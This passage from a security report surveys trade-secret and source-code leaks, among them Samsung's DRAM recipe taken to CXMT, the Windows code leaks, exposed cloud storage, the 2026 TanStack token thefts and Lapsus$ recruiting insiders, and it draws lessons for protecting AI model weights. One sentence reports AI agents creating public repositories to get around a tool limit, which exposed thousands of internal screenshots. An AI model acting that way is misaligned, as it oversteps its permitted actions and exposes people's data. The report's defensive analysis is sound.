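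A second TSMC case is still only an accusation. In July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

### Twelve notebook pages from Samsung

The most damaging copy in any of these cases may have been handwritten. In 2016 Samsung became the first company to make DRAM, the main memory in computers, with an 18-nanometre process, which it had spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing. The recipe for the process lists about 600 steps, with the equipment and conditions for each.

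South Korean prosecutors say CXMT, a Chinese memory company founded that year in Hefei, had a written plan to get the recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, and produce 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month from August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes the plan.

In September 2016 a Samsung engineer named Park, about to leave for CXMT, copied the process onto 12 pages of a notebook. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports this, drawing on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. If he copied every step, he fitted about 50 on each page. Prosecutors cited by Financial News (2026) say he chose paper because he feared that security systems would detect a phone or computer. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* mentions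 download controls and camera blocks, so Samsung had anticipated the more obvious methods.

CXMT also took precautions. It hired some of the Koreans through a fertiliser company it had set up. It told staff to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols on the messaging app WeChat if they were arrested.

Investigators found the recipe only in 2022, when they were searching a server in a separate case about chipmaking equipment and came across a presentation containing photographs of it. Park, by then in China, reportedly complained that he had told people not to take pictures. He has since disappeared and is the subject of an Interpol notice.

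#### Notes or memory?

Most of the defendants say they did not know that anyone had stolen the recipe. They argue that former Samsung engineers worked out the process together from experience and memory. If true, this would matter in law and to any company that wants to know what it can protect, since a company cannot check what an engineer remembers.

Prosecutors point to an abrupt change in CXMT's own recipe, which went from 536 steps to 615 after the company hired one more Korean specialist (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) reports a 98.2% match with Samsung's material.

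One defendant, Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, supported the prosecution's version. He testified that he was "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's, because in 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, which he said no company would do without a recipe it knew would work. But the photographs are better evidence than his testimony, because they show Samsung's document itself and don't depend on anyone's recollection. At his first trial Jeon said that engineers could rebuild the recipe from memory, and on appeal he said that this was impossible. The appeal court also cut his sentence from seven years to five in October 2026, partly because he was helping in other cases.

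Other cases are still open, and prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025. An appeals court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung manager who had led development at CXMT, to six years, but the Supreme Court sent his case back in early 2026. It ruled that courts should treat each step of a theft, such as acquiring a secret or passing it on, as a separate crime (Moon, 2026, *Supreme Court raises criminal stakes in Samsung chip tech leak*).

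#### What could catch a photograph

Samsung's rival SK hynix had a similar loss. An employee at its office in China downloaded documents from an internal server and printed or photographed them, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026).

An alarm for large uploads could not have detected Park's notebook, which had no network connection, or the photographs of TSMC's screens, since a phone can send pictures over a mobile network that the employer doesn't control. A company can log who opens each document, display the user's name faintly across the screen, or keep the most sensitive documents in a room where phones are banned. Logging seems to have worked at TSMC, though late. It would have helped less against Park if reading the recipe was part of his job, and a phone ban would not have stopped him.

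These methods suit short secrets. A terabyte of model weights would take 100 million photographs, even if each captured 10,000 legible bytes.

### Files lost through partners

Intel has lost confidential files at least twice in ways that seem to involve outside companies. In August 2020 Till Kottmann, a Swiss software developer, published about 20 GB of Intel's internal material, including firmware code, technical guides and circuit diagrams. Kottmann said the files came from an anonymous hacker, who claimed to have found them on a badly secured server. Intel instead thought that someone with legitimate access had downloaded the files from its Resource and Design Center, a site where it had made them available to customers and partners, and then shared them.

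In October 2022, nearly 6 GB of firmware code for computers with Intel's Alder Lake processors appeared on 4chan and GitHub. Intel confirmed the code was its own and said a third party appeared to have leaked it. The files contained references to Insyde, a firmware company, and to the computer maker Lenovo, and the GitHub account seemed to be connected to a Chinese firm that designs laptops. Nobody has publicly established which of these companies lost the code. Intel said it did not rely on secrecy for security, much as Microsoft had after the Lapsus$ theft that year. But researchers found that the files included what looked like a private signing key, which has to stay secret.

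Apple's drawings leaked from Quanta, a Taiwanese company that assembles its laptops. In April 2021 the extortion group REvil broke into Quanta and demanded $50 million. When Quanta did not pay, the group demanded payment from Apple instead, and published some of the drawings on the day Apple presented new products. The drawings showed connectors that Apple brought back on its MacBook Pro that October. REvil took the drawings down about a week later, and neither Apple nor Quanta has explained why. Quanta said the attack had affected a small number of servers.

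The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, did more lasting damage. In spring 2023 an extortion group called Money Message claimed to have taken 1.5 TB and demanded $4 million. After the group began publishing files, the security company Binarly found keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products. It also found keys for 116 products that used Boot Guard, an Intel feature that makes a computer check its firmware before running it.

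Boot Guard compares the firmware's signature with a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer burns that fingerprint permanently into the computer's hardware so that an attacker can't replace it, but this means MSI can't replace it either. MSI can use a new key for new models, but computers it has already sold will still accept firmware signed with the old one, which criminals could use to make malicious firmware look genuine. The keys would have been a tiny fraction of the 1.5 TB.

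### What are the files worth without a factory?

CXMT is the best test, because it had the recipe, experienced engineers and a lot of money. It still did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes and about five years later than planned. Asia Business Daily reports that the company had to keep modifying and checking the process to suit its own factory. It also paid separately for know-how. Prosecutors say three of the engineers received three to five times their Samsung salaries.

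Samsung took five years to develop the process (Farooqui, 2026, *Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets*), so CXMT took longer with the recipe than Samsung had without it. The recipe may still have saved CXMT time, because Samsung already had decades of experience and CXMT was starting from nothing. Measuring how much it helped would require knowing how long CXMT would have taken alone, which nobody knows.

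The eventual harm was probably large. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in sales in 2024 alone (Chen and Hsiao, *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*). CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier. But it still struggles with newer products, which require skill that a recipe from 2016 could not supply. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E chips, a fast type of memory used for AI, come out working, compared with about 70% at SK hynix (Reuters figures, cited in 권, 2026, *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*).

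MSI's keys could be used as soon as they leaked, without a factory. Stolen model weights would be more like the keys than like Samsung's recipe in this respect, because a thief could rent computers to run them and would not have to spend years learning to manufacture anything.

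## What happened when Microsoft shared Windows source code with outsiders?

Chip designers have to share files with the companies that make their products. Microsoft didn't have to share source code to build Windows, but it has let other organisations read parts of the code since at least 1994. Some of that code later leaked, and Russian government hackers accessed other Microsoft code. Microsoft says its security doesn't depend on keeping source code secret.

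### Who received the code, and why

Customers normally get Windows in a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. This makes it harder for an engineer to find out why a bank's software keeps crashing, or for a company to build a device that works with Windows. In 2001 Microsoft grouped its arrangements for sharing source code with such outsiders under the name Shared Source Initiative.

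| Recipient | Code on offer | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large business customers | Windows | Finding faults in their own programs |
| Systems integrators, which set up and maintain other firms' computers | Windows | Support, tuning and security checks |
| Device makers | Windows CE, for small devices | Changing the code and selling devices that run it |
| Universities | Parts of Windows and other products | Teaching and research |
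| Governments | Windows, and Office from 2004 | Checking the software's security |

The programme for systems integrators was free. Microsoft (2002) expected about 150 integrators in more than 30 countries to be eligible at first. Most recipients could only read the code, but Microsoft (2003) let device makers ship their own modified versions of Windows CE.

Governments that run their ministries on American software may want to check it for hidden weaknesses. When Microsoft (2003) announced its Government Security Program, it named NATO and Atlas, a body authorised by the Russian state, as signatories. Atlas's director said that Russian authorities had been less keen to use Microsoft products because they lacked the source code. Governments paid nothing and read the code in a special viewing tool, but had to visit Microsoft's campus to see the most sensitive parts, according to Directions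 on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003). Only about 60 of 193 countries qualified. Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) explains that a country mainly needed laws and policies that would discourage its government from appropriating Microsoft's intellectual property.

By October 2003 the Shared Source programmes served more than 650,000 developers, according to Microsoft (2003). Some of them saw only code for other products, so fewer, perhaps far fewer, had access to Windows source code.

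Governments now read the code through a website that lets them browse and search but not edit. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* counts more than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations. An agency that reads the code on Microsoft's servers doesn't need to keep a copy that someone could steal. But Mainsoft, a software company in San Jose, had its own copy.

### The crash file that pointed to Mainsoft

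On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 were online. *Microsoft Tricks Hacker Into Jail* (Poulsen, 2006) described two files of 200 MB each. Microsoft said they contained about 15% of the Windows source code, according to *Source code leak linked to Microsoft partner* (Fontana, 2004).

Mainsoft sold MainWin, which helped developers run Windows programs on Unix, a rival family of operating systems. It had licensed Windows code since 1994 and built millions of lines of it into MainWin. The leaked Windows 2000 code was a subset that Microsoft had licensed to Mainsoft for MainWin, according to *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (Mook, 2004).

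The best clue to the leak's source was a crash file from a Unix-like system, found among the leaked code. When a program crashes on such a system, the system can save the contents of the program's memory so that a programmer can work out what went wrong. *Windows2000 who relase the code?* (bladi, 2004), posted to a security mailing list within a day of the leak, described what the file contained. Someone had been using a text editor in a folder of Windows 2000 code when the editor crashed. The editor's memory included the user's settings, among them an email address at mainsoft.com and the company name "Mainsoft Co. Ltd."

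The crash file was dated 3 August 2001. If that date is right, someone copied the folder between then and February 2004, and could have had the code for up to two and a half years before it appeared in public.

Russ Cooper, who ran another security mailing list, warned that someone could have planted the references to Mainsoft. Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake thought that would have taken a lot of trouble. He told Fisher (2004), in *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft*, that Mainsoft had more likely put the code on a poorly secured machine and someone had broken in. His explanation is more convincing for Windows 2000 than for NT 4.0, because Cooper found no mention of Mainsoft in the NT code. eWEEK later wrote that both sets of code came from a compromised Mainsoft server, but did not say how it knew.

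Microsoft (2004) confirmed that the code was real and said the leak did not come from a breach of its own network. It also ruled out the Shared Source and government programmes as the source. Microsoft did not name Mainsoft in the statement, but Thurrott (2004) reported in *Microsoft updates code leak statement, fingers Mainsoft* that it had separately acknowledged the company as the source. Mainsoft said only that it was cooperating with the investigation. Mainsoft's licence was separate from the Shared Source Initiative, so Microsoft could truthfully clear the initiative even if one of its partners had lost the code.

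Microsoft put warnings on file-sharing networks and wrote to people who had downloaded the files. By January 2006, nobody had been arrested for the leak itself. That month, a court sentenced William Genovese to two years in prison for selling a copy he had found online. He had sold it for $20 to an investigator working for Microsoft, and again to an undercover FBI agent.

Genovese argued that he could reasonably think the code was no longer secret once it was on the internet. In *United States v. Genovese*, Judge Pauley ruled that a trade secret can stay legally protected after an illicit release, provided it does not become "generally known". Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Poulsen that Genovese would have had a viable defence at trial because the files were so widely available. The prosecution did nothing to remove the other copies.

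### The 32 TB that turned out to be 1.2 GB

In June 2017, The Register's *Heaps of Windows 10 internal builds, private source code leak online* reported a leak of 32 TB of data (8 TB compressed). The files were on BetaArchive, a site where enthusiasts collect old and unfinished software. The article grouped a large collection of Windows builds with a folder of source code named "Shared Source Kit".

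BetaArchive replied that the source code folder was only 1.2 GB, made up of 12 releases of about 100 MB each. The headline figure was therefore about 27,000 times the size of the source code. BetaArchive assumed that The Register meant a collection of builds added to BetaArchive's site on 24 March. OnMSFT's *BetaArchive accidentally leaks Windows 10 source code* quotes BetaArchive's statement in full.

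BetaArchive had a reason to downplay the leak, but others described the source code in similar terms. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked code was "a portion" of what it shared with hardware makers and other partners. OSNews' *32TB of Windows 10 beta builds, driver source code leaked* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who said the code covered things like USB, storage and Wi-Fi, not the core of Windows.

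The origin of the builds is less clear. The Register believed someone had taken confidential data from Microsoft's systems around March. BetaArchive said its builds came from forum members and people in Microsoft's testing programmes, and that newer versions had already replaced them. British police had just arrested two men on suspicion of hacking Microsoft between January and March. Morris (2017), in *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked*, cited the arrests as part of the "worrisome evidence" that the material came from hacks of Microsoft's network. SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked Online* found no confirmation of a link.

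### A leak with no known source

On 24 September 2020, source code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 appeared on 4chan and file-sharing sites. The total was 42.9 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan (Update, It Works)*, but this included code from older leaks. DSOGaming's *Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 OS source code has allegedly leaked* describes a separate 2.9 GB archive with only the XP and Server 2003 code. The new material was therefore about 7% of the reported total, though the 2.9 GB was compressed.

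The person who posted the collection claimed to have spent two months compiling it, and said hackers had passed the XP code around privately for years. Sophos also thought it unlikely that one hacker had acquired everything at once. Microsoft said only that it was investigating. The XP code could have come from a partner, a government or Microsoft itself, and nobody has publicly shown which.

If the story about private trading is true, strangers had Windows code for years with no public record of it. That is a reason not to put much weight on the fact that other files haven't leaked publicly.

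### What sharing did to the risk

A licence does not bind a hacker who breaks into a licensee's computers. If Wysopal was right about Mainsoft, Microsoft's contract could have helped only by making Mainsoft guard its machines better, and a contract does this reliably only if someone checks that the partner complies. A contract also lets the owner hold a partner responsible after a leak, but only if the owner can work out which partner lost the file.

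In 2004 the leak could be traced because the thief happened to leave the crash file in place, which a more careful thief would have deleted. If Microsoft had sent every hardware maker an identical Shared Source Kit, investigators could not have used the 2017 files to tell which one leaked them. They would have had a better chance if each partner's copy had carried different hidden marks, like those that studios put in films.

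Giving partners only part of the code worked better. The Windows 2000 files leaked in 2004 could not be compiled into a usable copy of Windows, according to InternetNews' *Mainsoft Eyed as Windows Source Code Leak*. The 2017 files mostly concerned devices. But partial leaks can be combined, and the 2020 collection put many of them in one download.

An AI developer can't easily use this approach. A partner that runs the model itself, such as a cloud company serving the developer's customers, needs all of the weights, because 15% of them would not produce useful answers. Each complete copy is another target for thieves. Other partners can send requests to a model on the developer's servers, much as governments can read Windows code on Microsoft's website.

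### When Russian intelligence read the code

The Russian intelligence operation that hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates also reached Microsoft. In December 2020, Microsoft (2020) disclosed that the intruders had used one account to view source code in a number of repositories. The account did not have permission to change any code.

The final report, Microsoft (2021), added that the attackers had downloaded some code. They first opened a source file in late November and lost access when Microsoft secured the accounts, but kept trying to get back in until early January. In nearly all the repositories they reached, they searched and then opened only a few files. In a small number they went further, and in some cases downloaded code for parts of Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), Intune (which manages companies' devices) and Exchange (its email server).

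The intruders' search terms suggested they were mainly looking for secrets such as passwords. Microsoft bans these from its code and runs automated checks for them. After the intrusion, it searched the current and older versions of the affected repositories and found no login details that still worked on its live services.

Three years later, Russian hackers found useful secrets in Microsoft's email instead. A group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into senior executives' accounts in November 2023, and Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) identifies the hackers as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March, Microsoft (2024) said the hackers had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying to use secrets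 they had found, including some that Microsoft and its customers had shared by email.

Microsoft was still trying to remove the intruders in March, about two months after finding them. It did not say which code they had reached or how much they had copied. These intrusions became public because Microsoft found and disclosed them, whereas the three Windows leaks came to light when someone posted the files.

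In 2003, Russia was among the first to sign up for Microsoft's programme for legally reviewing Windows source code. It evidently still wanted to get into Microsoft's systems, and the programme would not have shown it anyone's passwords.

### Security that does not depend on secrecy

Microsoft explained in its 2020 disclosure why it was not alarmed that the intruders had seen source code. Many of its staff can read code from other teams, and it plans its defences on the assumption that attackers know the code too. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs applied the same principle to ciphers in 1883, arguing that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret.

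This is also realistic for a company that has shown its code to so many outsiders. Wysopal pointed out in 2004 that people were already finding severe flaws in Windows without the source code, but Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense expected the leaked code to make flaws much easier to find. Microsoft's guidance for governments lists looking for vulnerabilities as one use of source code access, and an attacker can use the code the same way.

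Microsoft also had commercial reasons to keep the code private. When Genovese was sentenced, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison* (2006) that Microsoft considered the code its "crown jewels". This is consistent with Microsoft's later position, because a company can design a product to stay secure after its code leaks and still not want competitors to have the code.

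### Could an AI developer take the same position?

An AI developer could reasonably assume that attackers know how its security systems work, and perhaps even the design of its model. It could not treat the weights the same way, because someone who steals the weights of a closed model gains the use of a product that was otherwise unavailable. Stealing the Windows source code does not give a thief this advantage, since anyone can buy a copy of Windows.

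If leaked Windows code reveals a flaw, Microsoft can send its customers a fix, but an AI developer can't update a thief's copy of its weights. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights are closer to the key than to the cipher, but this key may have cost $100 million to make, and a stolen copy keeps working after the developer replaces the original. Encrypting the weights helps, but the developer still has to protect the encryption key and the computers that decrypt the weights to run the model.

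Microsoft's broader habit of assuming that an intruder is already inside the network also applies to model weights, but the permissions would have to be different. The account that the SolarWinds hackers used could read code but not change it, which protected Microsoft's customers from tampering. With model weights, an account that can read and copy the whole file is enough to steal them.

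## How do misconfigured servers and exposed credentials lead to bulk leaks?

Several companies have lost thousands of repositories (stores of source code and its history) because they left a server or storage account open by mistake or because a thief had a valid access token. Thieves find tokens in public code, take them from employees' laptops or collect them with malicious software packages. They also buy them, as the thieves who stole from Electronic Arts did.

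### Storage left open by mistake

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of private files while trying to share a few models. They had published image-recognition code on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a link for downloading the models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link itself granted access, so visitors didn't need to log in. Whoever creates such a link chooses which files it covers, what visitors can do with them and when it expires. This one covered the whole storage account and let visitors change or delete files as well as read them.

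The cloud security company Wiz found the link in June 2023, almost three years after the researchers first published it. The account also held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. Microsoft disabled the link within two days of Wiz's report and said the link had exposed no customer data. Anyone with the link could have copied all 38 TB, but there is no public evidence that a thief did. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it all would have taken about three and a half days.

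In October 2021 an anonymous 4chan user posted 125 GB of data from Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, including about 6,000 repositories and records of payments to streamers. Twitch said that an error in a server configuration change had let an outsider in, but that the leak did not include users' passwords.

Nissan's North American arm apparently made a simpler mistake, using "admin" as both the user name and password for a code server. It took the server offline in January 2021 after about 20 GB of source code, including code for its mobile apps, began circulating online. The login details were reported by Till Kottmann, who had published Intel's files the year before.

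Companies can also expose files to their own staff. In 2026, Meta exposed employee data in 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

AI agents now make similar mistakes. The company Glow Labs found that agents had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots and screen recordings from over 300 organisations, according to InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026). While checking code, the agents created public repositories to get around a limit in their command-line tools.

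### Why one token opens thousands of repositories

Companies often let programmers read many repositories, because one team's code depends on another's. A token issued to a programmer usually has the same permissions as the programmer, unless someone has restricted it. Whoever holds the token can list every repository it gives access to and download them all with a short program. Companies run similar programs to test code and make backups, so the downloads may not look suspicious.

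In September 2023 a Mercedes-Benz employee left an access token in a public repository. The security company RedHunt Labs found it in January 2024 and said it gave unrestricted access to all the code on the carmaker's internal GitHub server. That code included cloud keys, passwords and design documents. Mercedes cancelled the token on 24 January, 117 days after the employee published it. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone else used it.

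The New York Times accidentally exposed a credential for its third-party code-hosting service in January 2024. That June, a 4chan user posted 270 GB of the newspaper's data and said it contained about 5,000 repositories. The Times confirmed the exposure and said it had seen no sign of access to its own systems. Copying 270 GB takes 36 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

A leading model's weights are unlikely to be in an ordinary code repository, because GitHub rejects normal uploads of files over 100 MB. Developers are more likely to keep them in cloud storage, where the Microsoft files were. But a thief who copies a developer's code may find a password to that storage in it.

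### What thieves took in 2026

Attackers reached many companies' repositories in 2026, but not all of the companies have said what they lost.

| Company | Taken | Not taken, or not confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grafana Labs (May) | All its repositories | No access to customers' production systems |
| CrowdSec (May) | About 170 private repositories | No access to databases; no code changed |
| Mistral (May) | No confirmed list | 5 GB from 450 repositories, claimed by the thieves |
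| OpenAI (May) | Some credentials | No code or user data taken, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI (June) | No reported theft; researchers got into a repository | No report of copying |
| GitHub (May) | About 3,800 internal repositories | No confirmed volume in gigabytes |
| Meta (disclosed October) | Code for some products, some personal data | Internal systems not breached, according to Meta |
| 1Password (November) | Source code, some customer account data | Stored passwords not reached |
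| SAP (November) | No confirmed list | Copying and alteration of code, reported by the press |

### Malicious packages

Four of these cases began with an attack on TanStack, a set of free tools for building websites. Programmers build much of their software from free components called packages, which can run code on their computers when installed. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. These stole GitHub tokens and other credentials from the computers that installed them, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

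CrowdSec, a French security company, says the attack compromised the laptop of an employee who had just left. The company had kept his GitHub access open so that he could finish some work. On 22 May someone used a token from his account to copy the repositories. CrowdSec closed the account three days later, unaware of the theft, and the code appeared on a forum on 16 September. The token did not appear in the GitHub logs that CrowdSec could check, so the company had to ask GitHub to trace the token's history.

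The stolen files included the email addresses of 83 users, details of 51 potential investors, and the rules CrowdSec uses to decide which internet addresses to block. They also contained one credential that still worked, but it only allowed sending messages to a single notification channel. Someone tried it in August and gained no further access.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, responded to the TanStack attack on the day it happened. It replaced every credential it thought the attackers had stolen, but missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), a thief used that credential to start copying repositories on 14 May. Grafana's security team learned of the theft 43 hours later, after the thief had published a ransom demand. Grafana refused to pay. Most of its code was already public, so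 it had less to lose than a company that keeps its code secret.

The losses at the French AI developer Mistral are much less certain. Mistral (2026) said the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect its infrastructure. Its advisory does not mention stolen repositories. The 5 GB figure comes from TeamPCP, a hacking group that offered the files for sale, according to Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*. Rankiteo's *Mistral AI* put the price at $25,000 and said the files included code for training and testing models.

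Mistral's code was on sale again in September. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported that the code looked much like the material from May and that the company denied a new breach. The files may well be genuine, but at 5 GB they are far too small to contain a large model's weights. Mistral's Large 4 would take up about 100 times as much space, even at 4 bits per parameter.

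The same attack reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware got into some of the repositories those employees could read, but that the attackers took only "limited credential material". The repositories also contained code-signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced them as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

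An attacker stole GitHub's own repositories through a malicious code-editor extension installed on one employee's device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) puts the number of repositories at about 3,800. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* reports that the attacker called themselves TeamPCP. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told SecurityWeek that such extensions can read all the data on a programmer's computer, including passwords and keys. Programmers need to install tools for their work, and an attacker who compromises one popular tool can reach many companies.

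### Stolen employee accounts

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code and personal data from Meta. The company began notifying about 1,500 affected people in October. Meta said about 99% of the copied material was business information, mostly code. Staff had stored the personal data with it by mistake, against company policy. Meta's account gives no total, so the percentage does not show how large the theft was.

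Meta also said there was no indication that the attackers specifically targeted its information, according to The Yeshiva World's *META DATA BREACH*. If that is right, a company may lose its code to criminals who collect credentials in bulk and only later learn what those credentials give access to.

In late November the magazine Der Spiegel reported that hackers had used tokens belonging to employees of the German software company SAP to copy and change source code on GitHub. *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes SAP's statement that it had found no evidence of access to customers' business data. SAP confirmed an incident, but by 4 December it had not confirmed the token theft or the code changes, or said which repositories were involved, according to *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*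 (Rojas, 2026).

The breach at 1Password, a password manager, shows why changes to code matter. An attacker took over an employee's GitHub account and added code to the company's services to download customers' account records. ThreatRoundup's *1Password Breach* (2026) says the records included names, email addresses and account recovery tokens, though a thief could not open an account with the tokens alone.

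Three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's GitHub by exploiting two weaknesses in turn. First, they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help exploit a flaw in an image-processing tool used by OpenAI's user forum software. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software still used a vulnerable version. The researchers then exploited a faulty setting in the employee login system to take over an employee's account.

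*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers reported their findings on 24 June, and OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours. Their access shows that an outsider could reach the code, whether or not the researchers copied any.

### Working credentials in public code

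Anyone can search public repositories for credentials that programmers have left there. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes the largest such search among these cases. The company sells tools for detecting exposed credentials, so it has a commercial reason to publish a large number, but it explains how it arrived at this figure.

Truffle Security searched for credentials in 224 million public GitHub repositories from The Stack v3, a collection of code assembled for training AI models. The collection stopped adding code in August 2025. In July 2026 Truffle Security tested each possible credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 distinct credentials still worked, about one for every 413 repositories.

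Half of the working credentials had been public for at least 784 days. Truffle Security estimated their ages from the date when someone last changed the file, so the true ages could be longer. The collection excluded private repositories and contained only the current version of each repository's main code, so it would have missed a password that a programmer had deleted but that was still readable in the repository's history.

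The total does not measure how much damage the credentials could do, because a token that opens a company's whole code server counts the same as a key to an empty database. Some of the credentials may belong to abandoned hobby projects, and some Google keys are meant to appear on public web pages.

Truffle Security also reports that the number of working credentials per million files rose from 3.72 for files last changed in 2014 to 11.62 for files last changed in the first seven months of 2025. This is weaker evidence that programmers have become more careless, because owners have had 11 more years to cancel the credentials from 2014. Fewer of those would still work even if programmers had leaked them at the same rate.

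Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked uploads to public repositories when it recognises a credential in the upload, although the programmer can override the block. Truffle Security found that this roughly halved the rate at which credentials of the recognised types reached public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials it found were of types that GitHub does not block by default. Credentials that were already in public code also keep working until they expire or someone cancels them.

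### What AI agents have changed

Attackers have long used simple programs to search public code for strings that look like passwords. AI agents can also read the surrounding code to work out what a credential might give access to, and then decide what to try next. Previously, a person had to do much of that work, which limited how many leaked credentials a small group could use.

Microsoft found attackers using AI agents to search public GitHub repositories, according to Jones (2026) in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*. From late October, Microsoft's researchers saw someone log in to organisations' cloud accounts with working credentials. In one case the attackers copied data from cloud storage, where an AI developer might also keep weights.

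Another campaign took more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations (Cimpanu, 2026, *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*). The attackers broke into web servers through a known flaw and automatically checked which credentials worked. The security company CloudSEK identified six AI tools that the attackers used for different parts of the operation. Its evidence came from a log covering only ten days.

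Neither case shows how much the attackers would have stolen without AI. Still, a company that leaks a token should now expect someone to find and try it soon. Mercedes may have been lucky in 2023, when its token stayed public for almost four months without a known theft.

### What would have stopped these leaks?

Short-lived tokens would have helped in several cases. If Mercedes's token had expired after a day, it would have been useless long before RedHunt found it. The thieves used the stolen credentials at CrowdSec 11 days after the TanStack attack and at Grafana two and a half days after it, so a one-day limit would probably have stopped them too. Grafana has since started issuing short-lived tokens that each give access to only a few things.

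An expiry date does not stop a thief who acts quickly, since copying all of the New York Times' files could take less than an hour. Malware that stays on a laptop can also steal each new token. And someone has to choose a sensible date. Microsoft's link originally expired in October 2021, but someone renewed it until 2051.

Scanning code for credentials could have caught the Mercedes token, but only if the scan covered the employee's public repository as well as the company's own. Microsoft's scanner flagged the 38 TB link, but the company wrongly dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Scanning public code would not have stopped the TanStack thefts, because the malware took tokens directly from programmers' computers. Twitch and Nissan needed better checks on their servers, and Nissan also needed a different password.

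Companies can defend against malicious packages by refusing to install new versions until other people have had time to examine them. OpenAI was introducing such a rule in May, but the two affected computers did not have it yet. The attack also produced malicious versions of Mistral's own packages, which were available for about three hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them. However, waiting can also delay an urgent security fix.

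Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in nearly all of these cases. CrowdSec's departing employee presumably did not need all 170 repositories to finish his work. Microsoft's researchers needed to share only a few models and could have put them in their own storage account. An AI developer that publishes some models and keeps others secret should store the two separately, so that a mistake with a public link cannot expose the secret weights.

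## Can thieves buy access from employees?

A hardware key can defeat a fake login page, but it can't stop an employee from logging in for a thief. Several criminal groups have tried to recruit such employees, including at a car maker and a broadcaster.

### What the insider is asked to do

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that paid insiders handed over passwords, approved login prompts, or used their own access to do what the criminals wanted. According to Microsoft's 2022 account of Lapsus$, the group also asked employees to install a remote-control program such as AnyDesk on a work computer, which lets the thief work from a machine the company already trusts. Other groups want the files themselves or photographs of the screen.

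Some of these favours are easy to pass off as mistakes. Honest employees have approved false login prompts by accident, so a bribed employee who approves one can claim to have done the same.

### Lapsus$'s job advertisements

KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that Lapsus$ had openly sought insiders on several social media platforms since at least November 2021, often in both English and Portuguese. On Reddit, a core member offered employees of the phone companies AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week. On Telegram, the group advertised for staff at phone companies, large software and game companies, hosting firms and call centres, and said it wanted a way into the network, not data.

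According to the Board, Lapsus$ offered the $20,000 a week for SIM swaps, enough to buy 20 to 40 a week at the prices some phone shop workers accepted. The Board did not report how much Lapsus$ paid, and it is unclear how many employees replied.

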